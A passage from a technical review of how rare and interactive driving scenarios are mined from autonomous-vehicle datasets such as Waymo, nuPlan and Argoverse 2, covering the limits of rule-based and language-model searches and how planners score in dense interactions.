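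The interaction falls near the middle of each scenario, and a label identifies the two agents involved. In the interactive validation set, which researchers use to test joint forecasts, 77.5% of the pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist. Labelling pairs suits a merge better than the left turn, where the label can link the ego vehicle to the oncoming car or the pedestrian, but not both. The third road user still appears in the scenario, but the joint test doesn't require a forecast of that road user's motion.

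To check that the labelled agents influenced each other, Ettinger and colleagues compared their model's forecasts of one agent's motion with and without knowledge of what the other would do. Ding's team later made a similar comparison. The two forecasts differed by more than a fixed threshold for 73% of pairs in the interactive set, compared with 48% in the standard validation set. Both sets come from the same mined scenarios, so the result shows that the queries tended to pick out the right pair at the right moment, but not how much more interactive these scenarios are than ordinary driving.

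The collection is also getting old. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, point out that it has contained the same 103,354 scenarios since 2021. Later releases added lidar, camera features and better maps, but no new scenarios.

### Scenario types in nuPlan

Karnchanachari and colleagues used much the same method to sort the nuPlan data into 73 types of scenario. A program first extracted basic facts, such as a vehicle's speed or the moment when it was in two lanes at once. Each query combined several of these facts, and the program kept the 10 seconds before and after every match. People then checked 100 examples of each type. If too many were wrong, the team changed the query or dropped the type.

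According to the paper, this happened when the false positive rate was "below 90%", which would mean rejecting the good queries. The team presumably meant precision, the share of results that are correct. With 100 examples, a measured precision of 90% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

Recall, the share of real cases that a query finds, can't be inferred from precision. Karnchanachari's team writes that recall mattered less for its purposes, which is reasonable for a benchmark. A test of left turns needs examples that really are left turns, but it doesn't have to include every one in the dataset. Recall does matter for estimating how often a situation occurs, or when the missed cases might differ from the ones found.

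The team published the conditions that define the 14 scenario types in its planning competition. For "near multiple vehicles", the ego vehicle must be moving faster than 6 m/s and have more than six moving vehicles within 8 m. For "waiting for pedestrian to cross", a pedestrian must be within 8 m and less than 1.5 seconds from the meeting point, and the ego vehicle must still be moving.

Only six of the 14 types require another road user. The rest describe the ego vehicle's motion or location, such as high speed, a lane change or a drive through a pick-up area. "Starting left turn" requires only that the ego vehicle is moving and beginning a left turn across a junction, so a turn at an empty junction qualifies. A planner's average score on this type mixes easy turns with difficult ones, and researchers interested in conflicts would have to add conditions about the other agents.

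### Interest scores in Argoverse 2

A query gives a yes or no. The makers of Argoverse 2 instead gave each track a score for how interesting it was, as *Argoverse 2* (2023) explains. They began with 30-second logs that already carried tags for interesting or hard-to-forecast events. The score has five parts:

- the type of road user, with a preference for rare ones such as motorcyclists
- sharp turns and strong braking or acceleration
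- a complicated route, for example through a junction or across lanes
- the density of other road users nearby
- whether the track crosses the ego vehicle's intended route

The program then cut out 11-second scenarios and marked the highest-scoring track in each as the main one to forecast. This produced 250,000 scenarios, or 763 hours. The original *Argoverse* (2019) used a simpler score, which gave extra weight to turns and lane changes because they were rare.

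A score can find unusual combinations that nobody has written a query for. A motorcyclist who weaves through slow traffic toward the ego vehicle's path gains points on several counts, even if no scenario type describes that behaviour. But a bus that turns sharply at a crowded junction could also score well without any conflict, while everyone else waits at a red light. The dataset's makers found that tracks with higher scores were harder for a prediction model to forecast, but they did not test whether higher scores indicate danger.

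The main agent and the other agents whose forecasts count toward a model's score must also be visible to the sensors for all 11 seconds. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van halfway through the scenario therefore cannot be one of them, so models are less likely to be scored on the sudden encounters that matter most for safety.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues added a stage of human review to the automatic search. They reported how much driving was left after each stage in a case study of recent logs:

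| Stage | Miles left | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All driving in the case study | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automatic criteria | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After human review | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

Reviewers kept about 30% of what the automatic stage had found, which gives the final mileage. At an average of 25 mph, watching all the logs without a break would take 29 years, while watching the 6,888 miles would take about 275 hours. The engineers can also write looser rules because reviewers remove the errors afterwards. A query that is wrong 70% of the time can be used here, although it would have failed nuPlan's check.

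The criteria use automatic labels for objects, tracks, maps and predicted motion. They sort the scenarios into 11 categories, listed below with one example each. The last column is a rough division added for this report and does not come from Xu's team.

| Category | Sample criterion | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | An unprotected turn in heavy traffic or with a limited view | Interaction |
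| Pedestrians | A pedestrian crosses while hard to see | Interaction |
| Cyclists | A cyclist loses control nearby | Interaction |
| Cut-ins | An oncoming vehicle cuts across the ego vehicle's path | Interaction |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | The ego vehicle merges on a motorway | Interaction |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | The ego vehicle overtakes on a narrow road | Interaction |
| Construction | Roadworks force a change of route | Objects and road conditions |
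| Foreign object debris | There is an animal, broken glass or floodwater on the road | Objects and road conditions |
| Special vehicles | An emergency vehicle blocks the road | Objects and road conditions |
| Spotlight | A language-model search finds a chosen rare object | Objects and road conditions |
| Others | The scenario fits no other category | Either |

The two groups overlap. A worker directing traffic comes under construction, although the ego vehicle has to respond to a person, and a driver who pulls over for an ambulance is interacting with it. The distinction still matters because the groups test different abilities. A planner may have trouble with a mattress on the road because it didn't recognise the object, but it may have trouble with a merge even after tracking every vehicle correctly, because it wrongly predicted what the drivers would do.

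Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. The sample videos on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page are similarly mixed, with a flock of birds, a deer at night and a fallen scooter, but also a cut-in and a car driving against the traffic at 70 mph. An average score over the whole dataset therefore does not measure how well a planner handles rare interactions. Each segment is labeled with its category, so researchers can report the interactive categories separately.

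WOD-E2E contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, or about 22 hours in total. The paper's total of about 12 hours doesn't match that number of segments. The case study shows how selective the method is, but the published segments are a separate or much smaller selection. The 2,070 miles left at the end of the case study can't all fit in 22 hours, because a car would have to average more than 90 mph.

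### What the 0.03% means

The figure is a share of miles, which gives fast driving more weight, so it isn't the chance of meeting a long-tail scenario. A car that creeps forward 30 m in 20 seconds while waiting to turn left adds about 0.02 miles to the total. A 20-second motorway cut-in at 65 mph adds 0.36 miles, about 19 times as much. Slow encounters at junctions would have counted for more if Xu's team had measured the share of driving time instead.

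Converting the share into a number of events requires a guess about their length. If a typical long-tail scenario covers a tenth of a mile, which takes 20 seconds at 18 mph, the fleet encountered one about every 310 miles. In the 2013 figures that Kalra and Paddock used, American drivers had a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. By this rough estimate, long-tail scenarios are about 1,700 times as common as reported crashes, so most of them must end without a reported crash.

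The share also depends on the criteria. A stricter definition of an aggressive cut-in, for example, would lower the share even if the traffic were the same. The published criteria use terms such as "complex interactions" and "heavy traffic" without giving thresholds, so another team could not repeat the search on its own logs and expect a comparable number. The reviewers' standards matter just as much. If they had kept half of the candidates instead of 30%, the share would have been 0.05%.

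The percentage also depends on the fleet's routes. A fleet that drives in crowded city centres will encounter more cyclists and blocked lanes per mile than one on suburban roads, and a fleet that stays off motorways will record no motorway merges. The percentage applies only to where and when Waymo's cars drove for this set of logs.

The largest uncertainty is how much long-tail driving the rules missed. Reviewers saw only the 6,888 miles that the automatic rules had selected, so they could remove false positives but could not find what the rules had missed. The true share would be about 0.06% if the rules caught half of the long-tail driving, and about 0.3% if they caught a tenth.

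Checking this would mean reviewing a random sample of the rejected miles. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule used earlier for fatality rates, people would have to watch about 9,300 rejected miles without finding a rare scenario to show with 95% confidence that the rules missed no more miles than the reviewers kept. That is more work than reviewing all the candidates, and finding even one missed scenario would increase the number of miles to watch. Xu and colleagues do not estimate how much their method missed, so 0.03% is best read as the share it found.

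### How tracking errors hide real events

Rules are applied to the recorded tracks, so errors in the tracks cause errors in the search. De Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020) counted both missed and false detections in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, which few studies do. They searched four hours of driving, mostly on motorways, for cut-ins, where a vehicle changes lane and becomes the one directly ahead. Their program found 33 of the 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not happened.

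All three false reports came from poor measurements of the lane lines. In the missed cases, the sensors had not detected the other vehicle when it cut in, because something blocked their view or the vehicle came out of a blind spot. The search therefore lost some of the most useful cases, since a cut-in from a blind spot is harder to anticipate than one by a vehicle that has been in view all along.

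A track can also break when a tracker loses a car behind a lorry and gives it a new number when it reappears. The log then contains two cars, one that approached in the next lane and another that is suddenly in front, and neither performed a cut-in. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, found that broken tracks were a common cause of missed events in 850 logs from Argoverse 2. Their program requires the same vehicle to drive in the lane to the right, then partly enter the ego vehicle's lane, then be directly ahead and close.

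They ran the search with increasingly good data:

| Data used | Cut-ins found, out of 64 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks from camera images | 18 | 39% |
| The same, with labelled positions and speeds | 50 | 85% |
| The same, with a detailed map | 50 | 94% |

More accurate positions and speeds nearly tripled the number of cut-ins found. Adding the map removed most of the remaining false reports but recovered none of the 14 missed cut-ins. The list of 64 cut-ins came from simpler rules applied to the dataset's own labels, and people checked only some of it. The table therefore shows how closely two automatic searches agree, and both may have missed the same events.

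### How they create false ones

A search can also find the right moment but identify the wrong vehicle. When Ramdhan's team looked for episodes in which the ego vehicle followed another within 60 m, the program found 49% of them with the correct vehicle, and 77% if any vehicle at the right time counted. Mix-ups were especially common in dense traffic and on streets lined with parked cars. If the tracker gives a parked car's tracking number to one driving past, the log shows the parked car suddenly pulling out. The detector also sometimes recorded a single pickup truck as both a car and a truck, which a query for close passes would register as two vehicles in contact.

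These faults persist in good modern tracks. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026), an entry in a scenario-search competition on Argoverse 2, reports switched identities, broken tracks, missed objects and duplicate boxes in the tracks it started from. Its program repairs them by joining fragments that match in position, time, type and size, and by running the tracker backwards from later frames. However, the language-model search in *RefAV* (2025) made many mistakes even with correct tracks.

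Queries for hard braking are sensitive to much smaller errors. Suppose a car drives at a steady speed and its recorded position is 10 cm too far forward in a single frame. At ten frames a second, its speed appears to be 1 m/s too high and then 1 m/s too low. This drop of 2 m/s in a tenth of a second is a deceleration of 20 m/s², far harder than an ordinary car can brake. De Gelder's team avoided this problem by measuring the change in speed over a full second, which would reduce the same error to 2 m/s².

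But smoothing also weakens real events. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second loses 3 m/s. Averaged over a one-second window, that is only 3 m/s², so a query for braking above 4 m/s² would miss it. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose tracks combine earlier and later frames. They filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in 2023 and found that, by comparison, Waymo's dataset contained too few short following distances and abrupt stops.

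Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing may not be the main cause. The recordings came from different years, roads and sensors, and the taxis' software had changed. Ettinger's team had found Waymo's automatic boxes about as accurate as human labels for position, but as the 10 cm example shows, a track can be good enough for position and still be unreliable for measuring braking.

The left-turn query's second condition, that the ego vehicle has no green arrow, is also a weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7% of the traffic-light states in Waymo's raw data were missing or unknown. A query that treats an unknown light as no arrow will return protected turns, while one that requires a known state will miss most of the real cases.

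Even small error rates add up when a query has many conditions. If the log records each of the six conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all six will be correct in only 74% of real cases, so the query will miss about a quarter of them. A query with two conditions would miss about 10%. Each extra road user adds conditions and another track that can break, so this kind of search tends to miss the largest share of cases when several road users are involved.

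## Finding rare scenarios with learned models

A rule finds only the situations an engineer has thought to describe. Learned models can help by predicting which scenarios will cause planners trouble, turning a sentence into a search program, or rating video clips for how unusual and dangerous they look.

### Predicting which scenarios are difficult

Waymo tests planners under development by letting them drive the ego vehicle in simulations of logged scenarios. Some simulations end in a collision or near-miss, and people review a selection of them. In 2022, Bronstein and colleagues used the results to train a model that estimates a scenario's difficulty from the log alone, without running a planner through it:

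1. A program draws two pictures of each scenario as seen from above. One shows the ego vehicle's recorded path, and the other shows the road layout and everyone else's paths.
2. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers. Its training task is to tell whether two pictures come from the same scenario, which requires no human labels.
3. A smaller network converts the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It learns from 5,600 scenarios in which a planner caused a collision or near-miss in simulation, and 80,000 in which none did.

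This approach can find scenarios that look calm in the log. For example, the left turn in which the ego vehicle waits can still get a high score if planners under development tended to turn too early in similar scenes.

The score is not a probability. Across the 10-second scenarios that Bronstein's team later used to train a planner, it averaged about 0.16. Read literally, that would mean a collision or near-miss in one scenario out of six, when the real rate was extremely low. The main reason is that the team discarded most of the uneventful examples, reducing their number by several orders of magnitude so that they would not swamp the failures. If the score is accurate for the training examples, the correction is

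real odds = odds implied by the score × share of uneventful examples kept

If the team kept one uneventful example in 1,000, a score of 0.5, which implies even odds, would mean a real chance of failure of about 1 in 1,000. A score of 0.85 would mean about 1 in 180. Bronstein and colleagues left the score uncalibrated because fitting it to such a low rate was numerically unstable. Calibrating it would not change the ranking, which they used to sort the scenarios into ten equal groups. Some of their training methods also used the uncalibrated scores to decide how often to draw from each group.

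### Whether the score works for other planners

The model isn't given the identity of the planner that drove in each simulation. Its examples come from several planners in different areas, so one planner's peculiarities have limited influence, and the model mostly learns what is difficult for many of them.

Bronstein and colleagues tested this on a new planner trained by imitation, using logs recorded at least six months after those used to train the difficulty model. The new planner collided more often in the groups with higher difficulty scores. It also left the road or its route more often in those groups, although the difficulty labels covered only collisions and near-misses. In another experiment, the training program selected groups based on the new planner's errors. At its stronger setting, it drew at least 75% of its examples from the group with the highest difficulty scores.

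These results are good evidence that the score carries over between Waymo's planners, but they don't show that it would work for another company's planner, which might fail in situations that all of Waymo's planners handle well.

The score may partly reflect how crowded a scene is. Bronstein's team took equal numbers of scenarios from the ten groups and kept those with at least eight other vehicles that software could control. The most difficult group supplied 25.6% of the remaining scenarios, and the easiest 0.8%. The team acknowledged that a simple rule for removing nearly empty scenes might replace the model but did not test one, so it is unclear how much the model adds beyond a count of moving vehicles. The training labels also give a near miss the same weight as a severe crash.

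### Choosing scenarios by one planner's failures

Test14-Hard, a widely used set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, shows why it helps to use several planners. It was selected using a single planner, PDM-Closed, which is largely rule-based. For each of the 14 scenario types in the nuPlan competition, the set contains the scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored lowest.

Suppose two planners each fail in 100 of 1,000 scenarios, and both fail in 30 of the same scenarios. If a researcher builds a test from the first planner's 100 failures, the first planner fails all 100 and the second fails only 30. The second looks far better, although the two fail equally often over the full 1,000. The test also leaves out the 70 scenarios in which only the second planner fails.

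The bias also affects which situations appear in the test. A planner that keeps close to the centre of its lane will fail where it has to drive around a double-parked van, so a test based on its failures will contain many such scenes. It may contain few in which a planner has to judge whether an oncoming driver will give way. A low score for PDM-Closed on Test14-Hard is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with other planners. Score differences between other planners are more informative, but they still depend on which of PDM-Closed's weaknesses each planner shares.

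Choosing scenarios from the failures of several unrelated planners would reduce the problem. But for engineers who only want to repair one planner, its own failures are the right place to start.

### From a sentence to a program

*RefAV*, by Davidson, Ramanan and Peri at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces handwritten queries with descriptions in ordinary English. A search method receives a driving log and a description, such as "bicycle passing between bus and construction barrier". It must return the matching agents and the times at which they match, or nothing if the situation does not occur.

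The team's own method, RefProg, gives a language model a library of small functions for tasks such as finding vehicles that are turning or checking whether one object is near another. The language model combines them into a program, which then runs on the tracks. A slightly simplified program for part of the left turn might be:

```
vehicles     = get_objects_of_category("VEHICLE")
pedestrians  = get_objects_of_category("PEDESTRIAN")
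turning_left = turning(vehicles, direction="left")
on_crossing  = at_pedestrian_crossing(pedestrians)
matches      = has_objects_in_relative_direction(
                   turning_left, on_crossing,
                   direction="forward", within_distance=15)
```

The last function returns objects from its first group that have something from the second group in front of them, so the program returns vehicles turning left with a pedestrian on a crossing ahead. An engineer can read the program, find a mistake and correct it, which is much harder with a network that outputs only a score.

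To build a test set, Davidson's team had a language model write programs from the same kind of functions and describe each one in English. The researchers ran the programs on human-labelled tracks, watched videos of the matches and corrected the programs where necessary. This took about 200 hours. The test set has 10,000 pairs of a log and a description, and in 2,090 of them nothing in the log matches the description. Many descriptions are paired with several logs, so there are only 407 different descriptions.

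### Measuring a search

The main measure, HOTA-Temporal, checks whether a search found the right agents in the right places at the right times. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* gives the formula for one level of positional accuracy as

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, false and missed ones. Association accuracy measures whether the search follows the same agent over time. The final value is the average over 19 levels of positional accuracy.

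Suppose a car turns left for 4 seconds. A program finds the right car with perfect positions, but marks the turn as starting and ending one second too early. It has 3 correct seconds, 1 false and 1 missed, so its detection accuracy is 3/5, or 0.6. In this case, association accuracy and the final score are also 0.6. The one-second error lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, even though an engineer looking for left turns would probably be satisfied.

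*RefAV* compares several methods on this measure. All but the last used the same automatic tracks.

| Method | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Match images of each object to the description | 17.2 |
| Return every object of the right type | 19.2 |
| Write a caption for each object and compare it with the description | 20.2 |
| Give GPT-5 the tracks and map, and let it write its own code | 37.2 |
| RefProg | 50.1 |
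| RefProg with human-labelled tracks | 64.8 |

Matching images to the description did worse than using only the type of object it named. A cropped picture of a car leaves out the other road users and what happened before and after, so it cannot show who gave way to whom. RefProg did much better, but perfect tracks raised its score by only about 15 points. Most of the remaining 35-point shortfall must come from programs that did not match the descriptions.

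RefProg was also cheaper than letting GPT-5 write its own code. With GPT-5 as its language model, RefProg scored 42.3, and the whole test cost $13.89, compared with $77.59 for the other method. The difference would be far larger for a fleet with millions of hours of driving, because RefProg needs one program per description, however many logs there are, while the other method calls the model again for each log.

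### The scenario mining challenge

Davidson's team turned the test into an annual competition, the Argoverse 2 scenario mining challenge. The 2025 results come from the *RefAV* project page, and the 2026 results come from *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, a report by one of the competing teams (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of matching moments that the search found and the share of other moments that it correctly left out. A search that returns nothing scores 50%.

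| Year | Entry | HOTA-Temporal | Balanced accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Zeekr_UMCV (winner) | 53.38 | 76.62% |
| 2025 | RefProg (baseline) | 50.15 | 74.03% |
| 2026 | HYU_OASIS (winner) | 38.50 | 74.32% |
| 2026 | AutoMine (third) | 36.38 | 77.21% |
| 2026 | RefProg (baseline) | 26.27 | 68.07% |

AutoMine, from the carmaker Xiaomi, won a separate 2026 ranking for balanced accuracy. The score of the baseline, RefProg, fell by almost half in 2026, so the test, the scoring or the baseline's setup must have changed. The lower scores that year therefore do not mean that the methods got worse. The winner's lead over RefProg grew from 3 points to 12.

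Small leads may not mean much. *SMc2f* (2026) lists SM-Agent as the 2025 winner, but an entry with the same name scored 23.25 in the 2026 table, 3 points below RefProg.

Balanced accuracy also overstates how well a search would work on a fleet's logs. Suppose a search correctly classifies 77% of matching moments and 77% of all others, and one moment in 1,000 matches. Out of a million moments, the search would return 770 of the 1,000 matches and about 230,000 false ones, so only about one result in 300 would be right. The challenge doesn't show this problem because nearly four-fifths of its pairs contain a match. Its 1,000 logs also cover only about four hours of driving, so it tests whether a program can interpret a description more than whether it can find a rare event.

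### Errors in the generated programs

Language models often reverse spatial relations. In the left-turn program, swapping the two groups in the last function would return pedestrians with a turning vehicle in front of them, and the program would still run without an error. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (Chen and Greer, 2025) describes the same mistake, in which "a cyclist to the left of a bus" becomes "a bus to the left of a cyclist".

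Chen and Greer added instructions explaining which group goes where. They also returned error messages to the language model so it could repair programs that crashed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two changes raised the validation score from 43.3 to 46.7, and their system came second in 2025. The results include some programs that they corrected by hand because the programs still crashed after five attempts.

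Other programs run correctly but search for the wrong thing. *RefAV* gives three examples:

- For a bus that blocks the view of a red light, the program returned any bus close in front of the ego vehicle, because the library had no function for blocked views.
- For a bicycle following closely behind a vehicle, it returned moving bicycles that were behind a vehicle, whether or not they were following it.
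- For a vehicle that begins a lane change and then goes back, it required sideways acceleration to the left and right at the same moment, which is impossible.

The last example depends on the order of events, which matters in most interactions. Chen and Greer discuss a query for a truck that cuts off a car and makes it brake hard. A program can look for a lane change followed shortly by hard braking, but the car may have braked for a red light. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* (2026) is a competition based on descriptions that involve this kind of causal relationship.

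*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* describes several remedies. The system runs each program on real logs and gives the language model a summary of the results, including the types of object returned and the share of logs with no results. This makes it easy to spot a program that returns pedestrians instead of cars, or nothing at all, and it added 2.5 points on the validation set. Improving the function library produced a larger gain of 7.4 points. The new functions combine evidence from several frames, and some use a vision-language model to check details that tracks don't contain, such as traffic lights and blocked views.

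Programs built from a library of functions have an advantage in this competition because programs of the same kind produced 9,880 of the 10,000 test examples. The other 120 came from people watching the videos for interesting behaviour that the functions could not easily describe. On nuPrompt, a test with a different origin, RefProg only narrowly beat the best earlier method when both used the same object detector (0.265 against 0.259 on a tracking measure).

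### Rating clips with a vision-language model

A vision-language model can also watch the recordings itself, so nobody has to describe the situation in advance. *nuReasoning*, from UCLA and the driverless-car company Motional, used Gemini 3.1 Pro in this way on more than 100,000 clips, each 30 seconds long, from logs that engineers had already filtered. The model still classed 44.3% of the scenario types in them as normal driving.

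For each clip, the model describes the scene and the ego vehicle's behaviour, lists anything unusual, assesses danger and rarity, and then gives a score from 1 to 10. As in the earlier example of birds on the road, something unusual gets a high score only if it changes what the ego vehicle does.

| Score | What the clip shows | Share of final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | None |
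| 3–4 | Something unusual that does not affect the ego vehicle | None |
| 5–6 | A clear response, such as slowing or giving way, without an immediate conflict | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Higher risk, such as strong braking or a complex interaction | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | An imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard | 0.4% |

Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as real long-tail scenarios. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, each cut to 20 seconds around the moment when the ego vehicle had to decide what to do. Only about 80 of them scored 9 or 10.

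The confirmation rate is a useful check on precision, although the experts may have been more likely to agree with the model because they reviewed its classifications instead of labelling the clips from scratch. It does not measure recall, because no experts reviewed the clips that scored below 5. If the experts confirmed 20,000 clips, the model must have sent them about 24,500 and rejected at least 75,000. If 5% of the rejected clips were also long-tail scenarios, the search missed about 3,750.

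The rule about behaviour removes many irrelevant oddities, but it can also hide the ego vehicle's own mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out during the left turn, the ego vehicle fails to react and the pedestrian jumps back. Engineers would want to find this failure, but under the instructions it should get a lower score because the ego vehicle's behaviour did not change.

The model also receives only front-camera images, at one frame per second. A cyclist approaching from the side may never appear in them, and a brief swerve can happen between frames. The model has difficulty judging distance and speed too. In nuReasoning's test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on driving questions with numerical answers, which used several cameras, only 3.9% of the model's answers about geometry and 12.3% of those about motion were close enough to count as correct. Its ratings are therefore a poor substitute for time-to-collision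 or post-encroachment time for measuring how close two road users came to colliding.

### Looking rare and being rare

Gemini is instructed to estimate how rare a situation is in standard driving datasets, but it doesn't count anything in them. Its estimate depends on its training and on how the scene looks. A man in a chicken costume on the pavement looks rarer than two drivers who wave each other through and then both set off, but nobody knows which happens more often.

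Roadworks make up a large share of *nuReasoning*, which the paper attributes partly to how often they appear in the logs. They may be difficult and varied, but a search that returns so many of them is not selecting for low frequency alone. The paper also states that the share of clips in each score range does not represent how often such events occur in routine driving.

A vision-language model could help estimate how often a situation occurs if researchers ran it on a random sample of logs and had people check the clips it selected and some it rejected.

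### Mobileye's Meteor

Meteor, an internal tool at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, combines failures, language search and vision-language ratings. The only detailed descriptions of it come from Mobileye. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) reports that a vision-language model has written a description of about 120 words for every clip in a collection of millions of hours, and that it also rates each clip for visibility, rarity and complexity.

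Meteor's search starts with a failure of Mobileye's current driving model. An AI agent proposes a cause, for example that the model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. The agent then searches the collection for matching recordings, using phrases such as "torso visible, no legs", and runs the driving model on the results. If the model does significantly worse on them than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends examples for training. Where there are too few recordings, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial video.

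Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the aim as reducing

worst-case error = max over kinds of scenario *s* of (average error on examples of *s*)

Ordinary training reduces the average error over all driving. If a fallen motorcyclist appears in one clip in ten million and the model fails every time, these failures add only 0.00001 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so training does little to correct them. But the failure rate for that kind of scenario is 100%, so it determines the model's worst-case performance.

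Averaging within each kind of scenario keeps a single mislabelled clip from dominating the search. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that Meteor looks for recurring failures and leaves aside "black swans", which are essentially unrepeatable combinations of conditions. Meteor can therefore miss a dangerous failure if the collection has no similar cases, or if the agent cannot describe what they have in common.

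Mobileye has not published how often Meteor's explanations are right, how many of its search results match, or how people judge them. The test for accepting an explanation also looks weak. Most driving is easy, so almost any collection of unusual clips will produce more errors than average, even if the proposed cause is wrong. A fairer test would compare pedestrians whose legs are hidden with fully visible pedestrians at the same distance and in the same light.

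Most of the company's examples involve objects that are hard to recognise, such as debris and partly hidden people. They offer little evidence about interactions like the left turn, where the driving model may detect everyone correctly but misjudge who will go first.

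## How prediction models and planners perform in dense interactions

Several teams have found, using mined scenarios, that most prediction models and planners do worse when road users compete for the same space. How much worse depends on how the surrounding traffic behaves and on which failures lower the score.

### Forecasting the most intense events

Jiang and colleagues tested published prediction models on two sets of scenarios from the dataset each model was trained on. One was the dataset's ordinary test set, and the other was the 1,000 InterHub events with the highest interaction intensity, meaning those that would take the most braking and acceleration to resolve.

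Each model produces several forecasts, and the measures use only the one closest to what happened. The average error is the mean distance between that forecast and the recorded path, and the final error is the distance between them at the last moment. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best forecast ends too far from the recorded position.

| Model | Dataset | Measure | Ordinary test set | Most intense events |
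|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | Waymo | Average error | 0.75 m | 0.92 m |
| MTR | Waymo | Final error | 1.54 m | 1.78 m |
| MTR | Waymo | Miss rate | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| ContextVAE | Lyft | Average error | 0.24 m | 0.59 m |
| ContextVAE | Lyft | Final error | 0.54 m | 1.28 m |
| GameFormer | nuPlan | Average error | 0.93 m | 1.26 m |
| GameFormer | nuPlan | Final error | 1.85 m | 2.92 m |

MTR is a 2022 model that topped the leaderboard of Waymo's prediction challenge. Its average error rose by less than a quarter, but its miss rate nearly doubled, meaning that many more of its forecasts were badly wrong by the end of the forecast period. GameFormer's final error grew by more than a metre, even though its designers built it for interactive traffic. Near a conflict point, an error of 2.92 m can change whether a car is predicted to stop short or block the way.

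All of these figures are generous, because a planner can't identify the best forecast in advance. They are also a poor guide to the accuracy of current models, but they do show how much harder the intense events are for the same model.

Some of that difficulty may have little to do with interaction. Ordinary test sets contain a lot of easy straight driving, while InterHub events must involve crossing paths. Comparing these events with the same turns made at the same speeds on empty roads would show how much of the extra error comes from other road users.

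To study planners, Jiang's team used results from the OnSite challenge, a competition that Tongji University in Shanghai organised in 2023 and 2024 and that attracted more than 300 teams. The researchers took the ten best planners and averaged their scores for safety, efficiency and comfort combined in each of more than 700 head-on, crossing and merging scenarios. As interaction intensity rose, the average score tended to fall and more of the planners failed to complete the scenario. These results pool all ten planners, so they don't show whether some kinds of planner coped better than others.

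### How BehaviorBench scores a drive

Distelzweig and colleagues compared different kinds of planner in BehaviorBench. They tested each one in closed loop on the 1,000 scenarios that their composite score ranked as most interactive, and on another 1,000 that they drew at random from the same Waymo data. They repeated the tests with eight kinds of surrounding traffic.

The score for one scenario is

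score = *C* × *R* × *G* × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring)

*C* is 1 if the ego vehicle causes no collision, *R* is 1 if it stays on the road, and *G* is 1 if it reaches its goal. Each is otherwise 0. Comfort falls with every moment of hard acceleration, hard cornering or jerky driving. Alignment is the share of the time that the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction, and centring measures how close it stays to the middle of the lane. The reported scores are averages over all scenarios, multiplied by 100.

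A planner that completes the left turn perfectly aligned and centred, but with a comfort value of only 0.3, scores 0.86. A planner that hits the pedestrian, or waits so long that it never reaches the goal, scores zero. A low average can therefore come from dangerous or overly cautious driving.

The rule-based planner in the comparison is PDM, or PDM-Closed, whose failures define Test14-Hard. It assumes everyone else will keep their current velocity for the next four seconds. It then compares 15 ways of following its lane, mostly at different speeds, and uses the one that scores best for safety, progress and comfort.

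SMART is a motion-prediction model trained by imitation on the Waymo data. Distelzweig's team also used it as a planner. The self-play planner learned from 100 billion steps of simulated driving by individual cars, in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Its reward depended only on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

The table compares the three in traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from nuPlan's reactive tests.

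| Planner | Scenarios | Score | Goals reached | Collisions it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM (rules) | Random | 63.67 | 67.7% | 1.2% |
| PDM (rules) | Interactive | 23.99 | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| SMART (imitation) | Random | 47.71 | 58.1% | 3.9% |
| SMART (imitation) | Interactive | 27.72 | 34.0% | 14.3% |
| Self-play | Random | 58.77 | 92.2% | 1.4% |
| Self-play | Interactive | 46.69 | 80.2% | 4.0% |

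PDM, a rule-based planner, lost 62% of its score in the interactive scenarios, compared with 42% for SMART and 21% for the self-play planner. Poor performance in dense interactions is therefore not limited to learned planners.

PDM's collision rate hardly changed, while SMART's more than tripled. Nearly all of PDM's lost points came from scenarios in which it didn't reach the goal. Someone choosing a planner for a real car might reasonably prefer one that gets stuck over one that causes a collision in one in seven scenarios, even though the two have similar scores.

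The self-play planner reached more than three times as many goals as PDM in the interactive scenarios, but its score was less than twice as high. Its driving was rough and often misaligned with the lane, so it scored about 58 points per successful drive, compared with about 97 for PDM.

### What makes the interactive scenarios hard

PDM cannot change lanes, and the interactive set favours turns, lane changes and distant goals, so PDM would probably have failed some of these scenarios even on an empty road. Running the same scenarios without the other vehicles would show how many of PDM's failures come from traffic and how many from its design.

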